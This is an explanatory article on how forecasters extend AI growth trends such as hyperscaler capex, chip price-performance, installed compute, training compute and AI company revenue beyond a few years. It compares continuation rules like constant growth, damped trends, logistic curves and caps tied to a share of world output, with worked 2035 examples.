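# Extrapolating compute and adoption trends in AI forecasts beyond the first few years

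## What drives AI progress and use, and how fast each driver is growing

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually rest on a few quantities that have grown quickly for years, such as company spending on computing equipment, the amount of computation it buys, and the number of people who use AI systems. These quantities are the *drivers* of the forecast. A forecaster measures how fast each driver has grown, assumes how it will grow in the future, and works out what AI systems could do, or how widely people would use them, in a later year. The number of years ahead that the forecast covers is its *forecast horizon*.

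Long forecasts depend mostly on when the forecaster assumes growth will stop, an assumption that often matters little over two or three years. A driver that grows fourfold a year grows about a thousandfold in five years (4⁵ = 1,024) and about a millionfold in ten (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). If two forecasters agree on every measurement up to today, but one assumes the growth stops after five years and the other assumes it continues for ten, their final figures differ by a factor of about a thousand. A twofold disagreement about today's level matters far less, because it equals only six months of growth at that rate.

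### From money to capability, and back to money

The chain starts with capital expenditure (capex), a company's yearly spending on long-lived assets, which here are mainly chips and data centres. A few companies do most of this spending. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

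The capacity a given sum buys depends on price-performance, the amount of computation per dollar. Chips differ widely in computing power, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips by comparing their peak 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

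AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies. They use it for the final training runs that produce a model, the experiments that come before those runs, and inference (running finished models for users). OpenAI split its 2025 capacity about evenly between inference and research, including training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research capacity went to experiments rather than final training runs.

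*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. It doubles if a developer uses twice as many chips or runs the same chips for twice as long. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, and *effective compute* accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the algorithmic gain. If a developer trains with five times the compute, and new methods need only a third of the operations for the same result, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

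More effective compute generally yields more capable models, though capability has no natural unit. One widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then runs a model on the same tasks. The model's *METR time horizon* is the estimated task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. The METR time horizon is different from the forecast horizon. A forecast with a horizon of ten years could predict a METR time horizon of one month.

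Capable models attract users, users bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more chips. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop. Because the drivers are not independent, a forecaster who projects flat revenue and rising capex needs to explain how the capex would be funded.

### Yearly multiples, doubling times and logarithmic scales

On an ordinary chart, a quantity that grows fivefold a year looks almost flat at first and then rises almost vertically. Forecasters therefore plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which becomes less steep if growth slows. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, or OOM.

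The same growth rate can appear as a yearly multiple, as orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, or as a doubling time. For example, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute at 5× per year. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so this is 0.70 OOMs per year. A doubling is 0.30 OOMs, so the doubling time is 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Ten years of growth at this rate would be 7 OOMs, a factor of ten million.

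On a logarithmic scale, an error in the current level shifts a forecast by a fixed amount, while an error in the growth rate adds more error every year. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales mostly have 90% intervals that span a factor of about two. Because sales double every nine months, that uncertainty moves a forecast by nine months at most. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training compute is 4× to 6× a year. Over ten years, the low end gives growth by a factor of about one million and the high end by a factor of about sixty million.

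### Spending and what it buys

Capex is the best-measured driver, since listed companies have to report it. Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the five hyperscalers' quarterly filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and found that cash capex grew about 70% a year. Growth has since been a little faster. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, and puts the four companies' own guidance for the full year at $720–740 billion. The two series are not quite comparable, because Fitzgerald leaves out Oracle and includes finance leases. Neither series separates AI from other spending; about a third of Amazon's capex that quarter, for instance, was outside its cloud division.

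Estimates of growth in price-performance depend on the period measured. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a slower long-run rate, with a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year. Some of that long-run gain came from doing arithmetic with less precise numbers, which leaves little room for further gains because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The choice between the two rates matters little for a forecast of 2028, but over ten years, performance per dollar grows by a factor of 54 at 49% a year and a factor of 16 at 32%.

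Multiplying annual growth in spending (1.70×) by annual growth in price-performance (1.49×) implies that new computing capacity should grow about 2.5× per year. This matches Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× per year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

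The sales figures are estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides reported revenue by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive later disclosed that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. The model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is close enough for a growth trend, though the Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low.

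### New chips and the installed stock

Developers compute with the stock of chips already in place, and each quarter's or year's sales add to that stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and estimates that the stock tripled during that year. This means roughly 13 million were added in 2025.

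If, for illustration, yearly sales had then stayed at 13 million, the stock would still have grown by about 67% in 2026, 40% in 2027 and 29% in 2028. "Holding compute constant" can therefore mean holding either yearly sales or the stock constant, and a forecast that holds only sales constant still includes years of growth in the stock.

Epoch AI's count includes chips that have been sold but not yet installed. If the delay between sale and operation is one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If it is two quarters, about 12 million were. The count also doesn't subtract retired chips, which is reasonable while recent sales are much larger than old ones, but not once sales stop growing. With flat sales of 13 million a year and a working life of five years, the stock would level off at around 67 million.

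### One developer's compute and the world's

OpenAI has the clearest record of any single developer. It has disclosed that its data centres had an electrical capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold rise in two years, or about 4× a year. The 90% interval for the last figure is 1.3 to 2.2 million. The other leading developers publish less, and the interval for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million. The central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million, a little under 40% of the 16 million that were probably running.

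The best evidence for 2026 is spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in November that compute spending was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Spending is an imperfect measure of compute growth because rental prices for AI chips had already risen about 30% by May, so some of the extra money paid for higher prices rather than more computation.

OpenAI's compute has thus grown faster than the world's, increasing its share of the total. Epoch AI's analysis of models up to May 2024 similarly found that training compute for notable language models grew 9.5× a year from 2017, but that growth for the largest ones slowed to about 5× a year around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the biggest AI systems of other kinds. Fast growth from a small base is therefore weak evidence about how fast growth will be after the catching-up ends.

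The 5× figure for training compute growth since 2020 describes the years up to about 2024 well. It is less certain for 2026 because developers of closed models rarely publish how much compute they used, and Epoch AI has limited data on these models after early 2025. The largest run it lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are included. In the 2024 analysis, training compute for the largest models after 2018 grew 4.2× a year without two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3× with them. Over ten years, that gap compounds to an elevenfold difference in projected compute.

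### Capability, use and revenue

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, capability has grown linearly while the inputs have grown exponentially. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. This trend alone is not enough to predict how far the score would fall behind if growth in the inputs slowed.

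User numbers are the weakest of these data. OpenAI serves around one billion people, and Google's parent company Alphabet announced in October 2026 that its Gemini models had also reached a billion users, as reported in ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, an Israeli news story on the quarter's results. Each company chooses its own definition of a user, many people use both products, and one count per company is not enough to calculate a growth rate. The world has about eight billion people, so a service with a billion users can grow at most about eightfold. Use per person has no such limit. Alphabet reported that its models were processing almost 32 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute, four times as many as a year before.

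Revenue is better documented. You and Bye estimate that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Growth sped up each year, although there are signs of slowing within 2026. The later figures rest partly on press reports. For sales through cloud platforms, Anthropic also counts the customer's whole payment, while OpenAI counts only its own cut. This somewhat inflates the total, and the effect increases as Anthropic's share grows.

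The table sets the measured rates side by side and shows what ten more years of each would mean.

| Driver | Growth per year | Doubling time | Ten years at that rate | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, five hyperscalers | 1.7× | 16 months | 200× | Q2 2023 to Q1 2026 | Company filings |
| Chip price-performance | 1.49× | 21 months | 54× | Since 2023 | Estimated sales and prices |
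| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 9,500× | Since 2024 | Estimated sales |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | about 4× | 6 months | over 1 million× | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | Disclosed power use, converted |
| Training compute, largest language models | 5× | 5 months | 10 million× | Since 2020 | Estimates, sparse after early 2025 |
| Revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic | about 4.5× | 5–6 months | over 3 million× | Start of 2024 to August 2026 | Company statements and press reports |

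These rates cannot all continue, even without limits on money, chip supply or demand. A training run uses part of one developer's chips, which are part of the world's stock, and a part cannot outgrow the whole indefinitely. Epoch AI's deliberately naive calculation assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of world compute and grow it 4× a year while the world total grows 3×. Their share then doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five, after which they can grow little faster than the world does. To keep growing 4× a year, they would need the whole industry's compute to grow that fast. With price-performance improving 49% a year, capex would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold recently.

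## Ways to continue a trend after the first few years

The measured growth rates cannot all last ten years, so a long forecast needs two more assumptions about each driver. The *switch date* is when the forecast leaves the recent trend, and the *continuation rule* describes how the driver behaves afterward. One rule is to hold the driver constant, which can mean fixing its level, its growth rate or its share of the economy. These give very different results for a fast-growing driver.

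Suppose AI capex is $1 trillion in 2026 and grows 70% a year until 2028. The starting point is close to Epoch AI's estimate that AI capex would approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and 70% is the recent growth rate of the hyperscalers' spending. Capex then reaches $1.7 trillion in 2027 and $2.89 trillion in 2028. Wachter and Wachter's paper on AI and economic growth quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as envisioning a similar level, "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". The switch date is 2028, and the task is to forecast capex in 2035.

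In the formulas below, x(T) is the driver's level at the switch date T, h is the number of years after T, and g is the yearly multiple before T. Here x(T) = $2.89 trillion, h = 7 and g = 1.7. Some rules also need world output, W. An interactive forecasting model that Epoch AI built in 2023 uses $117 trillion for 2023. At 3% annual growth, W would be about $136 trillion in 2028 and $167 trillion in 2035.

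### Constant level, constant growth rate, constant share

With a *constant level*, the driver stays where it was at the switch date:

x(T + h) = x(T)

If capex stays at its 2028 level, it is still $2.89 trillion in 2035. This rule requires no data beyond the level itself. It suits a driver that has reached a limit in dollars, such as the most that investors will commit, and it makes a convenient low case. It is a strong assumption, however, because growth drops from 70% to zero within a year.

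The essay *Slowdown After 2028* applies this rule to the cost of a frontier training system, the cluster of chips that trains a leading model. That cost has been rising about 2.35-fold a year and at that rate would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay treats $140 billion as borderline plausible and $770 billion as out of reach unless AI has become much more capable by then, so it assumes that funding stops growing around 2028.

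With a *constant growth rate*, the driver keeps multiplying as before:

x(T + h) = x(T) × g^h

Since 1.7⁷ = 41.0, capex in 2035 would be $2.89 trillion × 41.0 = $119 trillion. That is about as much as world output in 2023, and 71% of assumed world output in 2035. In 2036, capex would exceed world output.

A forecaster who uses this rule assumes that funding, chip production, electricity and everything else behind the growth can keep expanding at the same pace. The rule needs a history long enough to show a stable growth rate, and a check that none of these inputs runs out within the forecast horizon. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* checks investment, data, hardware and energy before concluding that exponential growth will likely continue to 2030. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) offers a cruder rule of thumb, that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.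 Epoch AI's capex series starts in the second quarter of 2023, so the rule of thumb would extend that trend to about the middle of 2030.

Assuming a constant doubling time does little harm over a short enough horizon. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how growing compute affects agreements to restrain AI, assumes that installed compute doubles every six months with no end date. But its capability index rises from zero to its maximum in about 18 months. Compute grows only eightfold in that time, whereas it would grow a millionfold over ten years.

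Extending the revenue trend soon produces figures that look absurd or revolutionary, depending on one's view of AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* starts from about $20 billion of yearly revenue at the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold a year, and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It gives this extrapolation some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work, but it also notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

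The result also depends on which growth rate the forecaster holds constant. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and then holds growth at the 2029–2030 rate, so the constant rate already includes a slowdown. In the capex example, holding growth at 40% instead of 70% after 2028 would give $30 trillion in 2035 rather than $119 trillion.

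With a *constant share*, the driver grows exactly as fast as the economy:

x(T + h) = x(T) × W(T + h) / W(T)

Capex of $2.89 trillion is 2.1% of world output in 2028. Keeping it at 2.1% means capex grows as fast as output, at 3% a year, and since 1.03⁷ = 1.23, it reaches $3.6 trillion in 2035. This assumes that AI has become a mature sector that uses a stable share of the world's resources. The data are easy to find, because economists publish long-run growth projections. The 2023 Epoch AI model uses an OECD projection that implies growth of 1.9% a year up to 2060, which would give capex of $3.3 trillion in 2035. Capex and output must both include inflation or both exclude it, because growing capex in current dollars at the real rate of economic growth would unintentionally shrink its share of output every year.

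A constant share of world output is the natural choice for forecasts over several decades. If output grows 3% a year, a constant share is only 23% above a constant level after seven years, but more than four times as high after fifty. The method works less well if AI speeds up economic growth, because the forecaster then can't take world output from an outside projection.

### Damped trends and older trends

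Most people would expect between $3.6 trillion and $119 trillion, with growth slowing over several years. A *damped trend* produces this slowdown by shrinking the growth rate by a fixed fraction each period. Gardner and McKenzie developed it in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985) for series that rise by a roughly steady amount, such as monthly sales. A parameter φ (phi) controls the damping. If the latest trend is a rise of 10 units a month and φ is 0.8, the forecast adds 8 units in the next month and 6.4 in the month after. With φ = 1 the trend continues as a straight line, and with φ = 0 the forecast is flat.

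For a driver that multiplies every year, the damping applies to the logarithm of growth. Taylor (2003), in *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend*, tested this version, and Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, gives the forecast as:

x(T + h) = x(T) × g^(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

With φ = 0.8, the seven powers of φ add up to 3.16. Since 1.7^3.16 = 5.35, capex in 2035 is 2.89 × 5.35 = $15.5 trillion. Yearly growth falls from 70% to 53% in 2029, 40% in 2030 and 31% in 2031, and reaches 12% in 2035. If the forecast continued indefinitely, the exponent would approach φ/(1 − φ) = 4 and capex would level off at 2.89 × 1.7⁴ = $24 trillion. Because a damped trend levels off, it makes sense in a forecast over several decades to switch to a constant share once damped growth falls below the growth of the economy. In this example, that happens in 2041.

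Small choices in the damping have large effects. With φ = 0.7, capex in 2035 is $9 trillion, and with φ = 0.9 it is $35 trillion. Damping usually starts in the first forecast period. Gardner also describes a version that starts one period later, but sees no statistical reason for the delay. Here, starting later lets capex grow by the full 70% in 2029 and raises the 2035 figure from $15.5 trillion to $23.5 trillion. Forecasters also need to state the period φ refers to, since 0.8 a year is equivalent to about 0.95 a quarter.

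Analysts normally estimate φ from the data, but recent AI data can't determine it. As Gardner and McKenzie explain, a series with a strong trend should produce an estimate of φ near 1, which makes the forecast almost the same as one with no damping. Hyperscaler capex has grown strongly since 2023, so a statistical fit would probably produce such an estimate. The value has to come from judgement, or from older technologies that boomed and then slowed. *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, leaves out multiplicative trends because they tend to forecast poorly, although damped trends in general have a good record.

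Damping a trend assumes that growth gets a little harder with each step, without any single barrier that stops it. Construction times are a plausible reason. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that scaling up the largest AI data centres tenfold turns them into multi-year projects. Damping is the natural choice when a forecaster expects several such constraints to tighten gradually but can't put a date on any of them.

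A different approach is to assume that the boom is an exception and that growth eventually returns to an older, slower trend. Epoch AI used this rule in a projection of training compute that starts in 2022. Training compute had doubled about every 6 months since around 2010, when deep learning took off, and roughly every 20 months in the decades before, in line with Moore's law (the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). The projection moves gradually from the fast growth rate to the slow one:

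r(t) = r_fast^w(t) × r_slow^(1 − w(t))

Here r is the logarithmic growth rate, and the weight w(t) starts at 1 in 2022 and declines towards 0. With equal weights, the doubling time is √(6 × 20), or about 11 months. The rate of decline depends on a "reversion date", which the simulations draw at random to reflect uncertainty about it:

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2 × (reversion date − 2022)²))

The accompanying text states that the fast trend's weight is 0.5 on the reversion date, but the formula gives 0.61.

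This rule needs a long record from before the boom and a reason to think that whatever drove the older growth still operates. Training compute has a record going back to 1952, but AI capex has no such record because companies spent little on AI before the boom. A rough substitute is the growth rate of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, which Epoch AI puts at 23% a year. If capex growth slowed to that rate right after 2028, capex would reach $2.89 trillion × 1.23⁷ = $12.3 trillion in 2035.

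### Ceilings

A *logistic curve* starts almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling, K:

x(T + h) = K / (1 + (K/x(T) − 1) × g^(−h))

In a logistic curve, the driver's logarithmic growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so at half the ceiling it is half of what it was at the start. The curve suits processes in which growth causes more growth but also uses up a limited supply, as when people take up a product because others have it, until almost everyone does. The number of AI users is a natural candidate, since the world's population limits it.

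Spending has no such obvious ceiling, and the result depends almost entirely on which ceiling the forecaster picks. With a ceiling of $10 trillion, capex in 2035 is $9.4 trillion, and with a ceiling of $20 trillion it is $17.5 trillion. Forecasters can learn very little about where the ceiling is from data on the early, almost exponential part of the curve.

With a *hard cap*, growth continues at full speed until the driver reaches a limit, and then follows the limit. If the cap is a share c of world output, the rule is:

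x(T + h) = the smaller of x(T) × g^h and c × W(T + h)

If capex can't exceed 5% of world output, it keeps growing 70% a year through 2029, when it is $4.9 trillion. In 2030 it reaches the cap, by then $7.2 trillion, and afterward it grows with the economy to $8.3 trillion in 2035. A hard cap is the natural choice when a forecaster can name the limit and measure it independently of the trend. For example, a developer can't use more than 100% of the world's chips.

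The 2023 Epoch AI model applies a softer limit to spending on a single training run. If v is the spending that the trend would give and L is the limit, the model uses L × (1 − e^(−v/L)). Spending then approaches the limit gradually, and its growth eventually matches that of world output. However, the formula falls below the trend early. With a limit of 5% of world output, it would put capex at $2.35 trillion in 2028 instead of $2.89 trillion, and even in 2026 it would give 7% less than the actual $1 trillion. A forecaster who uses it needs to adjust the starting value to match current data.

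It is hard to know where any cap lies. The Epoch AI model, for example, uses an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46% for the largest share of world output that anyone would spend on one training run. In 2023 dollars, that is $16 billion to $1.7 trillion.

| Rule after 2028 | AI capex in 2035 | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rate, 70% | $119 trillion | 71% |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 | $15.5 trillion | 9% |
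| Slower trend, 23% a year | $12.3 trillion | 7% |
| Logistic, ceiling of $10 trillion | $9.4 trillion | 6% |
| Hard cap, 5% of world output | $8.3 trillion | 5% |
| Constant share (3% growth) | $3.6 trillion | 2.1% |
| Constant level | $2.9 trillion | 1.7% |

Some models calculate investment from its expected returns instead of using a fixed rule. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, does this and includes adjustment costs, which make rapid changes in investment expensive. Spending in the model therefore responds to what AI turns out to be able to do. However, this approach requires more assumptions about how much work AI can automate and what that automation is worth, and many of these are harder to check than a growth rate. Epoch AI's 2023 model uses simpler extrapolation, but according to its documentation, extrapolative models can overstate the chance of especially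 long timelines.

### Flat spending still buys more computing power

If capex stays at $2.89 trillion while price-performance improves 30% a year, the compute that companies buy each year still grows 30% a year. In 2035 they would buy 1.3⁷ ≈ 6.3 times as much as in 2028.

The 30% figure is close to the long-run average but low compared with recent data. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year since 2023 has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. After seven years of flat spending, the low end gives 8.6 times as much compute per year and the high end 35 times. Epoch AI's figure covers only the chips, while capex also pays for buildings, power and networking. The all-in costs in *Slowdown After 2028* suggest that this makes little difference. The full cost of a training system fell from about $45,000 to $22,000 per 10¹⁵ operations per second in about two years, an improvement of roughly 42% a year.

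The installed stock grows faster still. If a fraction d of the stock goes out of use each year, then:

stock this year = (1 − d) × stock last year + purchases this year

IEEE ComSoc (2025) reports that AI assets typically depreciate by about 20% a year. This accounting figure can serve as a rough value for d, though chips may well run for longer. Before the switch, purchases grow 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.21-fold a year. If they have grown at that rate for some time, the stock at the end of 2028 is 1.57 times that year's purchases. With flat spending, the stock then grows 63% in 2029, 46% in 2030 and 31% in 2035. By the end of 2035 it is about 10 times as large as in 2028, compared with 13.5 times if no chips went out of use.

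The result for 2035 depends heavily on which of these quantities the forecaster holds constant:

| Held constant from 2028 | Capex in 2035 | Compute bought in 2035 (2028 = 1) | Installed stock at end of 2035 (2028 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $2.9 trillion | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| Compute bought per year | $0.46 trillion | 1 | 2.7 |
| Installed stock | $0.14 trillion | 0.31 | 1 |

Freezing the stock when the forecaster meant to freeze spending makes the 2035 figure ten times too low. It also implies a crash in investment that few forecasters would knowingly predict. To keep the stock constant, companies would buy only enough chips to replace retired ones. Because chips keep getting cheaper, capex would fall from $2.89 trillion in 2028 to $0.7 trillion in 2029 and $0.14 trillion in 2035. A constant stock might be the right assumption under an international agreement that bans new AI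 data centres, but not for an industry whose budgets have stopped growing.

### One rule for each factor

The switch from dollars to compute is an example of splitting a driver into factors:

compute bought = spending × computation per dollar

Training compute equals spending on training multiplied by computation per dollar, so its yearly growth multiple is the product of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the leading models has grown 3.5-fold a year and their training compute 5-fold, which leaves about 1.4-fold for growth in computation per dollar. Spending depends on investors and revenue, while computation per dollar depends on chip design, manufacturing and profit margins, so there is no reason for them to slow at the same time. If spending stops growing and computation per dollar keeps growing at the same rate, growth in training compute falls from 5-fold to about 1.4-fold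 a year.

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates how much more slowly the computing power of AI training systems would grow if funding stopped growing. It has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, enough for a 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028. If funding stayed flat after that and price-performance grew 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

A forecaster who fits a single trend to total compute misses all of this. The Epoch AI projection that returns to a 20-month doubling time takes this approach, and Epoch AI states that it forecasts neither the cost of compute nor spending. Doubling every 20 months means growth of about 52% a year. If price-performance improves 49% a year, spending has to grow only 2% a year, roughly in line with the economy. If it improves 30% a year, spending has to grow 17% a year, which multiplies it more than 20 times over two decades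 and eventually becomes unaffordable. Epoch AI acknowledges that compute will double much more slowly than every 20 months if Moore's law breaks down and budgets grow only with the economy.

A single trend can also hide growth in the length of training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that the compute of the leading models has grown 4.8-fold a year, while the compute that the same hardware would deliver in a run of fixed length has grown only 3.2-fold. Longer runs account for the remaining factor of 1.5 a year. If both trends continued, the leading runs would last a full year by about March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. Developers are unlikely to let runs grow much longer than that, since the chips and methods they started with would be out of date by the end. A forecast therefore needs a hard cap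 on run length, even if it lets spending and chip quality grow as before. Omitting the cap would overstate training compute by a factor of up to 58 over ten years.

A forecast also needs to cap a developer's share of the world's chips, as the projection for OpenAI and Anthropic showed. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects a leading AI company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, with global compute growing 2.25-fold and the company's share of it growing 1.5-fold. Once the share stops growing, the company's compute grows only as fast as global compute, at 2.25-fold a year.

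The 2023 Epoch AI model gives each factor its own limit. Spending on a training run can't exceed a share of world output, gains from specialising chips for AI stop at a factor of 250, and gains from better algorithms stop at a central value of about five orders of magnitude above 2023. Treating the factors separately also makes it easier to see which assumptions were wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* does this for two influential forecasts, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, which underestimated growth in effective compute. It lists willingness to spend, the price of compute and the length of training runs separately.

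There is more than one way to choose the factors, and the choice can affect the result. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* proposed starting from physical production instead of money:

training compute = computation per area of chip × area of chips produced × share of chips used × training time

The commenter expects growth of about 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5, or 3.3-fold a year, for the next few years, which is close to the essay's 3.55-fold. After the slowdown, the commenter assumes that chip production keeps growing 30% a year and chip efficiency 20%, for a total of 1.56-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold in the essay. Over twenty years, that difference yields almost nine times as much compute. The essay's author replied that extra chip production doesn't help if the budget for a training system is fixed, because the cost per area of chip is unlikely to fall. The commenter also suggested that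 chip makers' high profit margins would shrink once spending slows, making computation cheaper. The author estimated that this would save at most around 60% of a system's cost, worth about three years of progress at the slower rate. Because the gain would happen only once, it belongs in the forecast as a single increase in price-performance that leaves the growth rate unchanged.

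## How long AI investment can outgrow the economy

A cap on spending as a share of output lets a forecaster calculate a switch date instead of guessing one. As long as AI investment grows faster than the economy, its share of output rises every year, and the fast growth has to end by the time the share reaches the cap. Analysts have made affordability arguments of this kind since at least 2018. The calculation has four steps:

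1. Measure current yearly spending. Worldwide AI capex is about $1 trillion in 2026.
2. Divide it by output to get the share, s. Here that is about 1% of world output.
3. Work out how fast the share is growing. If spending grows 70% a year (g) and output grows 5% (n), the share grows by a factor of 1.70/1.05 = 1.62 a year. Both rates include inflation.
4. Choose a ceiling, c, and calculate how long the share takes to reach it:

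years left = ln(c/s) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + n))

Counting from the middle of 2026, spending would reach a ceiling of 5% of world output in 1.609/0.482 = 3.3 years, in late 2029. It would reach a ceiling of 10% in 2.303/0.482 = 4.8 years, in the spring of 2031. The table gives the years left at other rates of spending growth, again starting from 1% of world output, with output growing 5% a year.

| Growth in spending per year | Years to 2.5% | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
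|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 6.9 | 12.1 | 17.2 |

If AI spending grows 70% a year, a ceiling of 10% of world output instead of 5% allows only 1.4 more years of growth at that rate. The growth rate matters more, because at 20% a year spending wouldn't reach even 5% of output within a ten-year forecast.

The result is the latest date by which growth must slow, given the ceiling. Growth may well slow earlier for other reasons, as most analysts expect.

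### Which ceiling is defensible

Past investment booms are the usual guide to how long AI investment can outgrow the economy. In *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), Goldman Sachs forecasts AI investment of 0.9% of world output in 2026, 1.3% in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028. For the United States alone, the figures are 1.8%, 2.5% and 2.8% of GDP. The bank's economists compare these with peaks of 2–5% of GDP in earlier build-outs of general-purpose technologies. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, gives more recent American peaks of 1.2% of GDP for telecoms in 2000 and 6.6% for housing in 2005.

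Analysts have already used such comparisons to set ceilings. 龙 reports in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* that Goldman Sachs strategist Ryan Hammond did this in June 2026 for hyperscaler capex in 2027. Hammond assumed that the extra investment in AI would reach 2–3% of GDP, as in the railway and car booms, and got a ceiling of $1.1 trillion. By September, his team expected more than $1.2 trillion.

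These historical peaks are shares of national output, so they can't be compared directly with a share of world output. Goldman Sachs estimates that $581 billion of the $1 trillion goes into projects in the US, which is why AI investment is twice as large a share of US output as of world output. If that ratio holds, investment equal to 5% of world output would mean about 10% of US output, twice the top of the historical range. Spending would reach the top of the range at about 2.5% of world output, in 1.9 years, or by mid-2028.

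The starting share also depends on which spending is counted. Epoch AI puts 2026 AI capex at 3% of US GDP, while Goldman Sachs puts it at 1.8%. Epoch's figure is higher because it includes worldwide spending. Starting from 3% instead of 1.8% makes the switch date about a year earlier.

AI hardware also wears out or becomes obsolete much faster than railways or houses. Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, put the useful life of AI chips at four to six years, compared with about 20 years for data centre buildings. In their baseline scenario, companies spend $1.13 trillion on computing hardware in 2031. If that hardware lasts five years, depreciation that year is $921 billion, so about four-fifths of the spending roughly offsets the loss of older equipment. An AI company that stops buying chips loses most of its capacity within several years, whereas a railway company could stop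 building and keep its network for decades. The ceiling on AI investment should therefore be a share of output that the economy can sustain year after year, which may be lower than the peak of a short boom.

Another way to estimate a ceiling, without historical comparisons, is to calculate when growth in AI spending would absorb all of the world's economic growth. With 2% inflation, the rates used above mean real annual growth of 2.9% for output and 67% for AI spending. Once AI spending reaches 2.9/67 = 4.4% of world output, another year of growth at that pace would use up the entire real increase in output, and the total of consumption and all other investment would stop growing. Above 4.4%, that total would have to shrink. AI spending would reach 4.4% of output in about 3.1 years.

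If a forecast assumes that AI doesn't speed up economic growth, 2.5% of world output is a reasonable central ceiling for AI investment, and 5% is a high one. A ceiling of 10% requires an argument that AI will change the economy itself.

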